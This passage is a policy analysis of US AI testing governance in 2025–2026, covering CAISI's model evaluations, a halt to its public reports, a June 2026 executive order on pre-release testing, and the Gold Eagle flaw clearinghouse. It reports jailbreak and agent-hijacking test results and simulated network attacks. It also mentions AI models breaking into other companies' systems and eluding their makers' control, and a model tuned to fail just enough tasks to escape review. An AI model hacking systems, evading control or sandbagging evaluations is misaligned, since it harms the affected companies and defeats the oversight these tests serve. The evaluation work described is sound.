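Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. The legal notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* list it as item (ggg) among the many Biden orders he cancelled with one signature. The revocation ended the Commerce Department's instructions to collect reports from developers and NIST's instructions to write red-teaming guidelines. It also removed the basis for the plan to make the infrastructure guidelines mandatory.

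Work that agencies had already done under Biden's order did not disappear automatically, so on January 23 Trump signed a second order directing three White House advisers to review all of it immediately (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of strengthening American dominance in AI. The second order also called for the action plan that later directed NIST to revise the AI RMF.

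Much of this work survived the revocation of Biden's order. The AI RMF was backed by an act of Congress. The generative AI profile was already final, and NIST left it online. AISI continued and later became CAISI. The Defense Production Act did not depend on the order, so a later administration could use it to propose a similar reporting rule.

The agreements with the companies also outlasted the order, at least in Anthropic's case. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how CAISI and the UK institute tested several versions of the company's jailbreak defense before deployment, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic says the findings helped it strengthen its safeguards. The company has an interest in appearing careful, but its account is good evidence that testing continued after January 2025.

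### The arguments for and against

Biden argued that the country could not get the benefits of AI without reducing its risks, and that reducing them required reliable tests before people used the systems. The order included a reporting duty because developers know far more about their models than the government does. Without reports, officials might learn of a dangerous capability only when somebody used it.

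In their 2024 platform, Republicans had promised to repeal the order, arguing that it held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. The Trump White House repeated both complaints in January 2025 and called the order's requirements unnecessarily burdensome. The complaint about ideology concerned provisions such as those on equity and civil rights, which had little to do with red-teaming or computing clusters.

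The complaint about burden is weak if it refers to the reporting rule, which BIS estimated would cover at most 15 companies, all of them wealthy. It is stronger as a worry about requirements that might follow. Biden had told agencies to work toward making the infrastructure guidelines mandatory, so companies had some reason to expect that voluntary advice would become law. Trump could have cancelled that provision and kept the reporting rule.

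## The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the halt to its public reports

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned AISI into CAISI in June 2025, and the center kept testing models and publishing some of its findings. A year later, White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its model assessments. Testing continued, which makes CAISI the main federal AI effort to stall because results were withheld. But at least two assessments came out after the reported instruction, so it isn't obvious what the public lost.

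### The new mission

The center's new name dropped the word "safety", and its job changed too. Under NIST's mission statement, the center tests American models for national security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also tests foreign models for their capabilities, foreign influence and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), and helps industry develop voluntary standards.

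Biden's order listed evading human control through deception as one of three dangers used to define a dual-use model. The center's mission statement omits this danger, except that testers should look for covert, malicious behavior in adversaries' systems. The words "such as" in the statement leave room to add it back. By September 2026 there were alarming reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, so the danger had arguably become demonstrable.

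The center's mission statement does not require it to publish. The closest thing to a requirement is an instruction in the July 2025 AI Action Plan to "conduct research and, as appropriate, publish evaluations" of Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Khanna (2026) quoted that passage in a letter to Lutnick. The center apparently had no comparable instruction for American models.

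### What the center published

The center's first big public report appeared on September 30, 2025. Testers compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

- On software and hacking tasks, the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
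- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.
- With a common jailbreak, that same model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives.

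Lutnick used the release to announce that "American AI dominates". In November the center evaluated another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking from Moonshot AI. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out, but behind the leading American ones.

### One evaluation in detail: DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 the center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download, on nine benchmarks and compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The center published the results on May 1.

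| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond: 285 hard hacking challenges | 32% (estimate) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench: rewriting software tools in another programming language | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing reported bugs in real software | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2: abstract reasoning | 46% | no result | 63% | 79% |
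| FrontierScience: olympiad and research-level science | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| Three mathematics contests (range) | 96–97% | 90–93% | 92–95% | 96–100% |
| Overall score | 800 | 749 | 999 | 1260 |

The overall score comes from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. If many students sit papers that share some questions, a statistician can estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time. The center treated models as students and tasks as questions. In its version, the probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

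p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

The center then rescaled ability so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time, and Opus 4.6 about 76 percent.

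DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall score was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so the center put the lag at eight months. DeepSeek's own tests placed the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which suggested a lag of only two months. The center also compared the model's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini on seven benchmarks. DeepSeek's model cost less on five of them, and across all seven the difference ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more.

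### Is eight months right?

How DeepSeek's model compares with the best American models depends heavily on the choice of tests. It nearly matches them in science and mathematics but falls well behind on the hacking challenges, PortBench, and ARC-AGI-2. The center built the hacking challenges and PortBench itself, and it keeps PortBench private.

A private test is useful because developers cannot train on it, even by accident. A gap that appears mostly on unfamiliar tasks is also what one would expect if a model had been tuned to familiar ones. The center committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score to check that it was running the model properly. The charge that it picked tests to embarrass DeepSeek therefore looks weak.

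Other choices are more open to criticism. Outsiders cannot check PortBench. The center ran only some of the hacking challenges on DeepSeek's model and used the statistical model to estimate the full score. It gave equal weight to each of five subjects, so ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test of the nine, counts for roughly as much as the three mathematics contests together. A single ability score also relies on the assumption that a model's strengths rise and fall together, but DeepSeek's model is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking. A water utility worried about being hacked would want the hacking score by itself.

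The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that the center's chart showed a widening gap between American and Chinese models, while an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis showed a steady one. The outlet also suspected a political agenda. In July the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the UK AI Safety Institute) found that the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models had shrunk during 2026 (reported in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). This finding covers only hacking and compares open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, but the leading open models the institute tested were Chinese.

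The center's next report supports the same conclusion. In July it judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to be about as capable overall as an American model released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as one released four months earlier. One model doesn't establish a trend, but a center trying to flatter American developers probably wouldn't have published these findings.

The DeepSeek V4 Pro report was also narrower than the September 2025 release. It covered ability and cost, but not hijacking, jailbreaks or Communist Party narratives. The center's public reports had therefore begun to omit security and censorship findings a month before it was reportedly told to stop publishing.

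### Guidance on testing, monitoring and agents

The center also worked on how others should test AI systems. NIST AI 800-2, a guideline on running automated benchmarks on language models, came out as a draft in January 2026. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the result. The draft is the latest known version.

According to NIST, a companion document, NIST AI 800-3, argues that evaluations are more valid when evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model for analyzing the results. Suppose a language model completes forty of the hundred break-in tasks on the simulated water plant. The tester may want to know how well the model does on those hundred tasks, or on break-ins of that kind in general. The score is the same in both cases, but the margin of error is wider in the second, because another hundred tasks might have been easier or harder. If a report doesn't specify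 which of the two it is measuring, readers can mistake a small chance difference between two models for a real one.

NIST AI 800-4 covers monitoring AI models after release. Monitoring is needed because a model might do badly on the water-plant test in the laboratory and then do much better once users connect it to new software. The center held workshops with practitioners and reviewed the research literature, and NIST published the findings in early 2026. The document is complete, but it describes current practices and difficulties rather than giving developers instructions.

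The center's work on AI agents is at the earliest stage. In February 2026 it announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which aims for agents to work securely on their users' behalf and be able to work with one another. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, told AP that November that there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even on a task as simple as booking a flight. Testers have tended to check whether the agent booked the right flight, but it can do that and still make a serious mistake along the way, which testers can find only by examining every step.

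The center also signed an agreement to support testing when the government buys AI for USAi, a service that gives federal agencies access to AI tools. The agreement could eventually give the center's methods some force through federal contracts.

### April to November 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the center's director. The White House forced Burns out after four days. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that officials had realized Burns used to work for Anthropic. The administration was feuding with the company at the time, and other press accounts, also based on unnamed officials, link the removal to that feud. No official seems to have given a reason on the record.

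Chris Fall took over the same month. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and later worked at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government.

On May 5 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes how the agreements work. Like AISI's original agreements, they cover testing before and after release. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. Evaluators from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. By the time of the announcement, the center had completed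 more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

The announcement was soon removed. The Wall Street Journal reported on June 9, citing people familiar with the matter, that White House officials had told the center to take it down. Hindustan Times also carried the story, as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. NIST's website supports part of this account, since on June 4 the center's news list had the DeepSeek report of May 1 at the top and no entry for the agreements. The removal seems to have affected only the announcement, as there is no report that anyone cancelled the agreements.

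The same Journal story first reported the publication halt. Unnamed sources said that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the center to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out an executive order on testing that President Trump had signed the week before. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing. Others were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that the center already did. OpenAI had been urging officials to preserve the center's power.

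Fall resigned in July, after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official described the appointment as interim from the start, and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of CAISI and still held both jobs in November.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House in June about the halt. On August 13 Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick to justify the departures of both directors, the removal of the agreements and the block on publishing. He also asked whether the center would test future Chinese models for propaganda, and requested answers by September 1. Khanna's letter treated Fall as another director whom the White House had ousted, which conflicts with the department's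 account.

The center took its present name, CAISSI, in the autumn. NIST was using "super intelligence" on its main AI page by September 30, and in October the trade press described the center's new name as recent. The mission seems unchanged, except that "SI" has replaced "AI".

On November 8 the Associated Press reported a more important change. Officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. AP did not name the office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. The center formally remained part of the Commerce Department. An informal reporting line can matter as much as a formal one, because staff may write a draft differently if they expect a White House office to read it. It also leaves no public order for Congress to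 examine.

### How complete was the halt?

AP's November description of the center as having stopped publishing its research is wrong if it means that all publication stopped in June. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, a week after the Journal's story. The center completed its assessment of the model on July 8 and published it on July 17 (CAISI, 2026). The center and its British counterpart then published a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3. In October, Scale AI released a chemistry benchmark it had developed with the center.

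| Date in 2026 | Publication | Published by | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 17 | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | The center | Ability, security and safeguards |
| July 23, updated August 12 | Preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 | The center and the UK institute | Hacking |
| October | DualChem benchmark | Scale AI | Help with chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the first of these, is a substantial report of 21 pages. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused during ten tasks that required it to build working attacks on software step by step. It answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did. However, none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it.

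An appendix also gives results for American models. On a benchmark of attacks on the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 41, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 38 and GLM-5.2 scored 21. The center ran the American models with some safeguards switched off. So even after the reported instruction, it published figures on how well the most dangerous American models could attack software.

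The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) had a narrower subject. The testers put the model inside a simulated company network of about 20 computers and told it to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 had reached step 11 and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. A real company would be harder to break into, because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, but a small and badly defended company might not be much harder.

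Neither July report included a test for censorship or propaganda, which supports Khanna's complaint.

These reports may have appeared because officials began approving reports one at a time. This is a guess, but it would explain why the published reports were about China and left out censorship, and why AP could still describe publication as having stopped. Two other explanations seem less likely. The instruction might have exempted Chinese models, but every known model assessment that the center had published under its new name was of a Chinese model, so an instruction with that exemption would have stopped almost nothing. The halt might also have been short, since the Journal's sources tied it to the period when agencies were carrying out the June order, but both reports first appeared in July, while that work was still going on. The latest known assessment is of Kimi K3.

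The public had never seen most of the center's results. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but the known public reports from the center and AISI covered only a handful of models. The last known separate report on an American model was the one on OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. The halt therefore ended a small series of reports, nearly all about Chinese models. The larger set of results, from tests of American models before release, had been private throughout the center's existence.

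The work behind those results continued. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models and doing research (*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*). The Journal's sources also said internal testing was ongoing. Transformer reported that the center seemed to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government restricted access to it.

The October benchmark is further evidence, and this time people spoke on the record. Scale and the center had been partners since February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the benchmark, DualChem, has 600 questions, and Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it. The models usually answered even when they had recognized that a question could have a harmful use. A private partner could publish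 this work while the center kept quiet, which suggests one way around a halt, provided the partner wants to publish.

Developers could also publish the center's findings in the documents they release with new models. In July, Transformer found that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credited the UK institute with discovering several vulnerabilities and the American center with none.

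### Should the results be secret?

Officials seem never to have explained the halt publicly. When the Journal asked, a White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross for protecting Americans while promoting innovation. The security case for the halt therefore has to rest on officials' actions elsewhere and on points that even the critics concede.

Suppose the center found that an unreleased model could complete sixty of the hundred break-in tasks on the water plant. If it published the score, the plant's operators would know to prepare, but a hostile government would also learn which company's weights were worth stealing, perhaps months before release. If the center also described how the model had succeeded, it would be publishing something close to instructions. Publishing the tasks would let developers train on them, which Scale's head of policy gave as a reason for keeping DualChem's data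 private.

The June executive order took a similar view, since it put the government's hacking benchmarks into a classified process.

The Pentagon has made a broader argument for withholding a different kind of test result. In 2026 its weapons-testing office took its annual reports off the public web. A defense official said that adversaries could use AI to assemble detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities, according to Army Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). By this reasoning, reports that are harmless individually might be dangerous together. Critics replied that the Pentagon was escaping scrutiny, and pointed out that it had already cut the office's staff by some 74 percent. The law requires the Pentagon to publish those reports, whereas the center has no such duty.

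The security argument is strong for unreleased American models but weak for most of what the center was publishing. Anyone, including the Chinese government, can download and test DeepSeek V4 Pro or GLM-5.2. Withholding a report on these models keeps the information mainly from those without a testing team, such as a hospital deciding whether to use a cheap Chinese model.

Senator Budd, a member of the president's party, made the same point in a letter of June 26 (Budd, 2026). Budd accepted that foreign governments might steal American technology or use malicious prompts to disrupt it, and praised the National Security Agency's expertise, but argued that published findings help other researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. The senator asked the White House to let the center work alongside the security agencies and to allow publication "to the extent possible".

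Other critics worry more about American companies. If a White House office sees the results first and they are never published, officials could soften a finding that would embarrass a favored developer, and nobody outside would know. AP also reported the opposite view, that a center closer to the president might gain prominence and money. Both could be true, because a center with more influence inside the government would probably test more, but the public would have less reason to trust any reassuring result that officials chose to release.

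A partial answer is to publish scores and methods but withhold the dangerous details. The center already did this with GLM-5.2, publishing success rates and descriptions of its tests while keeping its hijacking benchmark and biology questions private. Five Democratic senators proposed a similar split in August, when they asked the administration to explain its restrictions on access to American models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported that they requested "an unclassified response, with a classified annex if necessary".

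## The June 2026 executive order on testing models before release

Officials reportedly halted CAISI's public reports while agencies carried out an executive order on testing. The order was a response to one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 the model found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a software's makers don't know about, in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A list of such flaws is as useful for attacking software as for repairing it. A water utility, for example, would want to fix the flaws in its control system before attackers had a model as good as Mythos. The order's main idea was therefore to give the government and selected defenders the best hacking models before everyone else.

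Trump's advisers disagreed about how far to go. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, publicly compared the plan to how the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) describes two camps. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, saw Mythos as a national security emergency. David Sacks, a technology investor who had been the president's AI adviser until March, wanted to protect American companies from regulation. Sacks argued that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months anyway, so the government should harden American systems and leave American developers alone. But early access was also meant to help harden those systems, and six months is a short time to do it.

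By the time a draft leaked in May, the plan had already been weakened to make the reviews voluntary. Tom's Hardware mentions reports that an early, unsigned version would have made them mandatory.

### The postponement of May 21

The White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to a signing ceremony on Thursday, May 21. Trump called it off a few hours beforehand. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, adding that the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. He did not name those aspects in the remarks quoted by Görgen and in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*.

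The Washington Post reported that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had each spoken with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. An unnamed source told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Musk and Meta denied the reports about them.

The evidence is strongest for Sacks's role in the postponement. Görgen reports that Sacks had told a senior White House official he feared voluntary reviews would one day become mandatory, and Sacks later praised the change in the signed version. The evidence for Musk's and Zuckerberg's roles is weaker. Even if both calls took place, their timing doesn't prove that they changed Trump's mind.

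The draft required nothing of developers, so it could not literally have been a "blocker." But companies may find it hard to refuse a request from the White House, and the draft would have given the government up to 90 days with each covered model. CAISI had just estimated that the best Chinese model it had tested was eight months behind the American frontier. A company that held back a finished model for three months would have given up more than a third of that lead. The worry about losing that lead was reasonable if the review would start only when a model was ready to sell, but weaker if the government could test the model while the developer was still doing its own checks.

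### What changed in the signed order

Trump signed the order privately on June 2, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. The Federal Register published it as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gives the largest role to the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency in the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a Homeland Security agency unconnected to CAISI, also takes part.

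| Provision | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Length of government access | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Who tests | The NSA, in classified evaluations | The NSA, Treasury and CISA develop a classified benchmarking process; no named tester for the access period |
| Who decides which models are covered | The national cyber director's office, CISA and NIST help define them | The NSA director, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and CISA's director |
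| NIST's place | Agencies consult its director | Agencies consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director |
| Confidentiality | Classified evaluations; other terms probably as in the signed order | Classified benchmarking; protections for secrecy, security and intellectual property during access |
| Mandatory licensing | Ruled out | Ruled out |

The middle rows probably exaggerate the differences, because the account of the draft comes from press reports and the account of the order from its full text. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compared the two versions and found only two notable changes, the shorter access period and the new role for the Commerce Secretary. Some in the industry had wanted an access period of 14 days.

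Press coverage made the revision sound larger than it was. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* listed the clause against mandatory licensing among the order's concessions, but Görgen had already quoted the same words from the May draft. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, said Sacks had won a delay but still lost when "practically the same document was signed anyway".

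Sacks disagreed, calling the 30-day limit "a game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying their releases. He also wrote that participants in the White House discussions had agreed to apply the order only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not to every new version. The order contains no such restriction and lets the NSA set the threshold.

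The clause on licensing gave companies limited protection. As Just Security pointed out, a mandatory licensing system would have needed authority from Congress, and the order invokes none. The clause also applies only to the order's section on frontier models, so agencies kept their powers under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market.

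Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the NSA's role but called the order a rehash of earlier proposals, including some from Biden's 2023 order. The two orders are only partly alike. Biden required developers to report their training plans and test results, while Trump asked for the models themselves and let developers refuse. Trump's order also deals only with hacking, while Biden's definition of a dangerous model included help with weapons of mass destruction and evading human control. According to Daily, Halse and colleagues, lawyers at a private firm, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models, because "that level of government overreach would have chilling effects".

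### A model's path through the process

Suppose a developer has a model that completes sixty of the hundred break-in tasks on the water plant, and plans to give it to a few partners on October 1 and to the public on November 1. The steps below come from the order, and the details of the later framework come from unnamed sources who spoke to reporters.

1. **Contact.** The developer asks the government whether its model, still in development, counts as a covered frontier model. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.
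   *Left open:* which office to approach. In September companies still had no clear answer, according to sources in Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

2. **Benchmarking.** Officials measure the model's hacking ability with the classified tests.
   *Left open:* the tasks, the number of attempts, who runs the tests and whether the developer must switch off the model's safeguards. Officials share the assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so the company might not learn its own score.

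3. **Decision.** The NSA director decides whether the model is covered. Only cyber capabilities count under the order, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.
   *Left open:* the threshold, the time the director may take and whether the developer can appeal.

4. **Government access.** If the developer agrees, the government can use the model from September 1, up to 30 days before the partners get it. The model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), and officials from several offices would share the review.
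   *Left open:* what the reviewers look for, who leads them and what they do if they find something alarming.

5. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government choose the partners together. On October 1 the maker of the water plant's control software might get the model and start looking for flaws to fix.
   *Left open:* who qualifies, whether foreign governments can, and how long the partners have before the public release.

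6. **Release.** The public gets the model on November 1. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives the government no authority to block a launch.
   *Left open:* whether anyone publishes the results, and what happens to a company that declines a request to wait.

The framework reportedly complicates the third step. Axios's sources said it defined a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but didn't clearly define either term. One source paraphrased the government's definition as "you know what I mean". The NSA's secret threshold may supply the missing definition, but companies that don't know it can't plan around it.

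The framework's exclusion of open models is harder to defend. Testing before release is most useful for open models, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. The exclusion makes sense as a way to avoid burdening small developers and university groups, but a capability threshold would already spare most of them.

OpenAI went through something like this process before the framework existed. It showed officials its plans for GPT-5.6 and, at the government's request, released the model on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, which followed the next day, 13 days after the limited release began. GPT-5.6 was a new version of an existing model, which suggests that officials were interested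 in more than the rare leaps Sacks had described.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, cites this episode and the export controls in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* as proof that the system is voluntary in name only. The think tank is right that OpenAI had a strong reason to agree, having just seen what happened to Anthropic. But there is no public evidence of what officials would have done if OpenAI had refused. A licensing system would also normally have published criteria and a way to challenge a refusal.

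### The framework, finished in private

The order gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design the voluntary framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft. On August 3 a White House official said the framework was finished by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official would not describe its contents or say when companies would start using it.

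The next day White House staff presented the framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The companies agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), but the administration had no plans to publish it. Smaller developers and makers of open models were mostly absent from the discussions. Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, so a company lawyer would have had no copy to consult when checking whether a new model was covered.

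Officials had classified the benchmarking process but not the framework. Still, a White House official told Axios that leaving something unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to release the framework publicly "baffling", according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

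Pressure to publish grew after a series of break-ins by AI systems. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic later disclosed three break-ins by its own models. Axios's sources said the final framework had no process for companies to publicly report harm a model caused before its release. This omission is serious because the government's 30 days come near the end of development, and a model can break into another company's systems long before then. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

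In early September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued the administration to enforce a freedom-of-information request for the framework and the legal authority behind it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). A coalition of 28 groups, including Public Citizen on the left and Americans for Prosperity on the right, wrote to Trump on September 9 asking him to release the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). They warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could strengthen those companies' hold on the market, and that Congress needed to see it before writing its own rules.

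The White House announced its separate Accord with six companies on September 29 but kept the framework private. A week later, two Democratic senators asked about the industry's influence on the framework, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026). It was still unpublished on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Almost everything the public knows about its contents comes from unnamed people who had seen it or heard about the meetings.

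### Gold Eagle

A more public result of the order was Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. Trump had told the Treasury Department to form one within 30 days, working with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. The White House announced it on July 14, twelve days after the deadline, and said it was already taking in reports of vulnerabilities and deciding which were most urgent (White House, 2026).

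AI has made such a service more useful because models can find flaws faster than people can sort through the reports. Suppose a bank and an AI company both use models to scan the same pump-control software and report the same flaw. Gold Eagle's software, which CISA and the Treasury launched in August, checks the reports and removes the duplicate. If the flaw qualifies, CISA opens a case in VINCE, its existing system for telling software makers about vulnerabilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. The maker can then write a patch for the water plant to install.

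Gold Eagle cannot order the maker to write the patch or the plant to install it. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted in July that the administration had not specified which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Data protection matters because a central list of unpatched flaws would be valuable to any hostile government. Companies also had reason to be cautious because the main legal protections for sharing such information with the government were due to expire on September 30, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*.

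Gold Eagle does not test models or decide which are covered, and its launch left the order's review process unchanged. The two programs could still help each other. The order tells CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A trusted partner that used an unreleased model to find software flaws could report them to Gold Eagle, and the software's makers could fix them before the model was released to the public.

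### Should the benchmarks be classified?

A hostile government that obtained the benchmarks could work out which attacks American officials knew how to detect. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but acknowledges this advantage of secrecy. Secrecy also stops developers from training on the tasks, including training a model to fail just enough of them to escape review.

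But outsiders can't judge the quality of a secret test. Suppose the NSA set its threshold at sixty of the hundred water-plant tasks. A model with a true success rate of 60 percent would usually score between 50 and 70, so luck could decide whether the order covered it. If the benchmark were public, the developer could run it several times and dispute a borderline result. Hickok warns that under the order, even the people who built the model might not learn its score if they lacked security clearances.

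Hickok also points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Without an outside check, nobody could show that two companies with the same score had received the same treatment. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that the administration could use its say over early access against companies in conflict with it. Anthropic was already suing over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk.

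Classified benchmarks are also hard to reuse. NIST's robot tests became useful outside the government because buyers could run them and a private body could turn them into a standard. A hospital cannot run the NSA's hacking tests on a model it wants to buy, and ASTM cannot standardize them. If the NSA has found a better way to measure hacking ability, most people who need it will have to develop their own method.

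The case for keeping the tasks secret still seems strong, but the case for hiding the threshold is weaker. An adversary would learn little from knowing that a model becomes covered when it solves sixty out of a hundred unknown tasks, although a developer might aim to score just below the threshold. Auditors with security clearances could check the scoring without publishing anything.

None of this justifies hiding the framework, which officials never classified. The 28 groups accepted that the White House might need to withhold some parts, and asked for the standards, structure and working details of the rest. The procedure for contacting the government is not a military secret, and a small company that trained a model as good at hacking as Mythos would need to know it.

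## The September 2026 White House Accord and earlier company pledges

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed and published a safety pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while the testing framework was still secret. The Accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. It leaves the standard to the companies, which design their own controls, hire their own auditors and meet regularly to agree on best practices. The result would not meet OMB's definition of a voluntary consensus standard, because the Accord gives other interested parties no role in setting it and no right of appeal.

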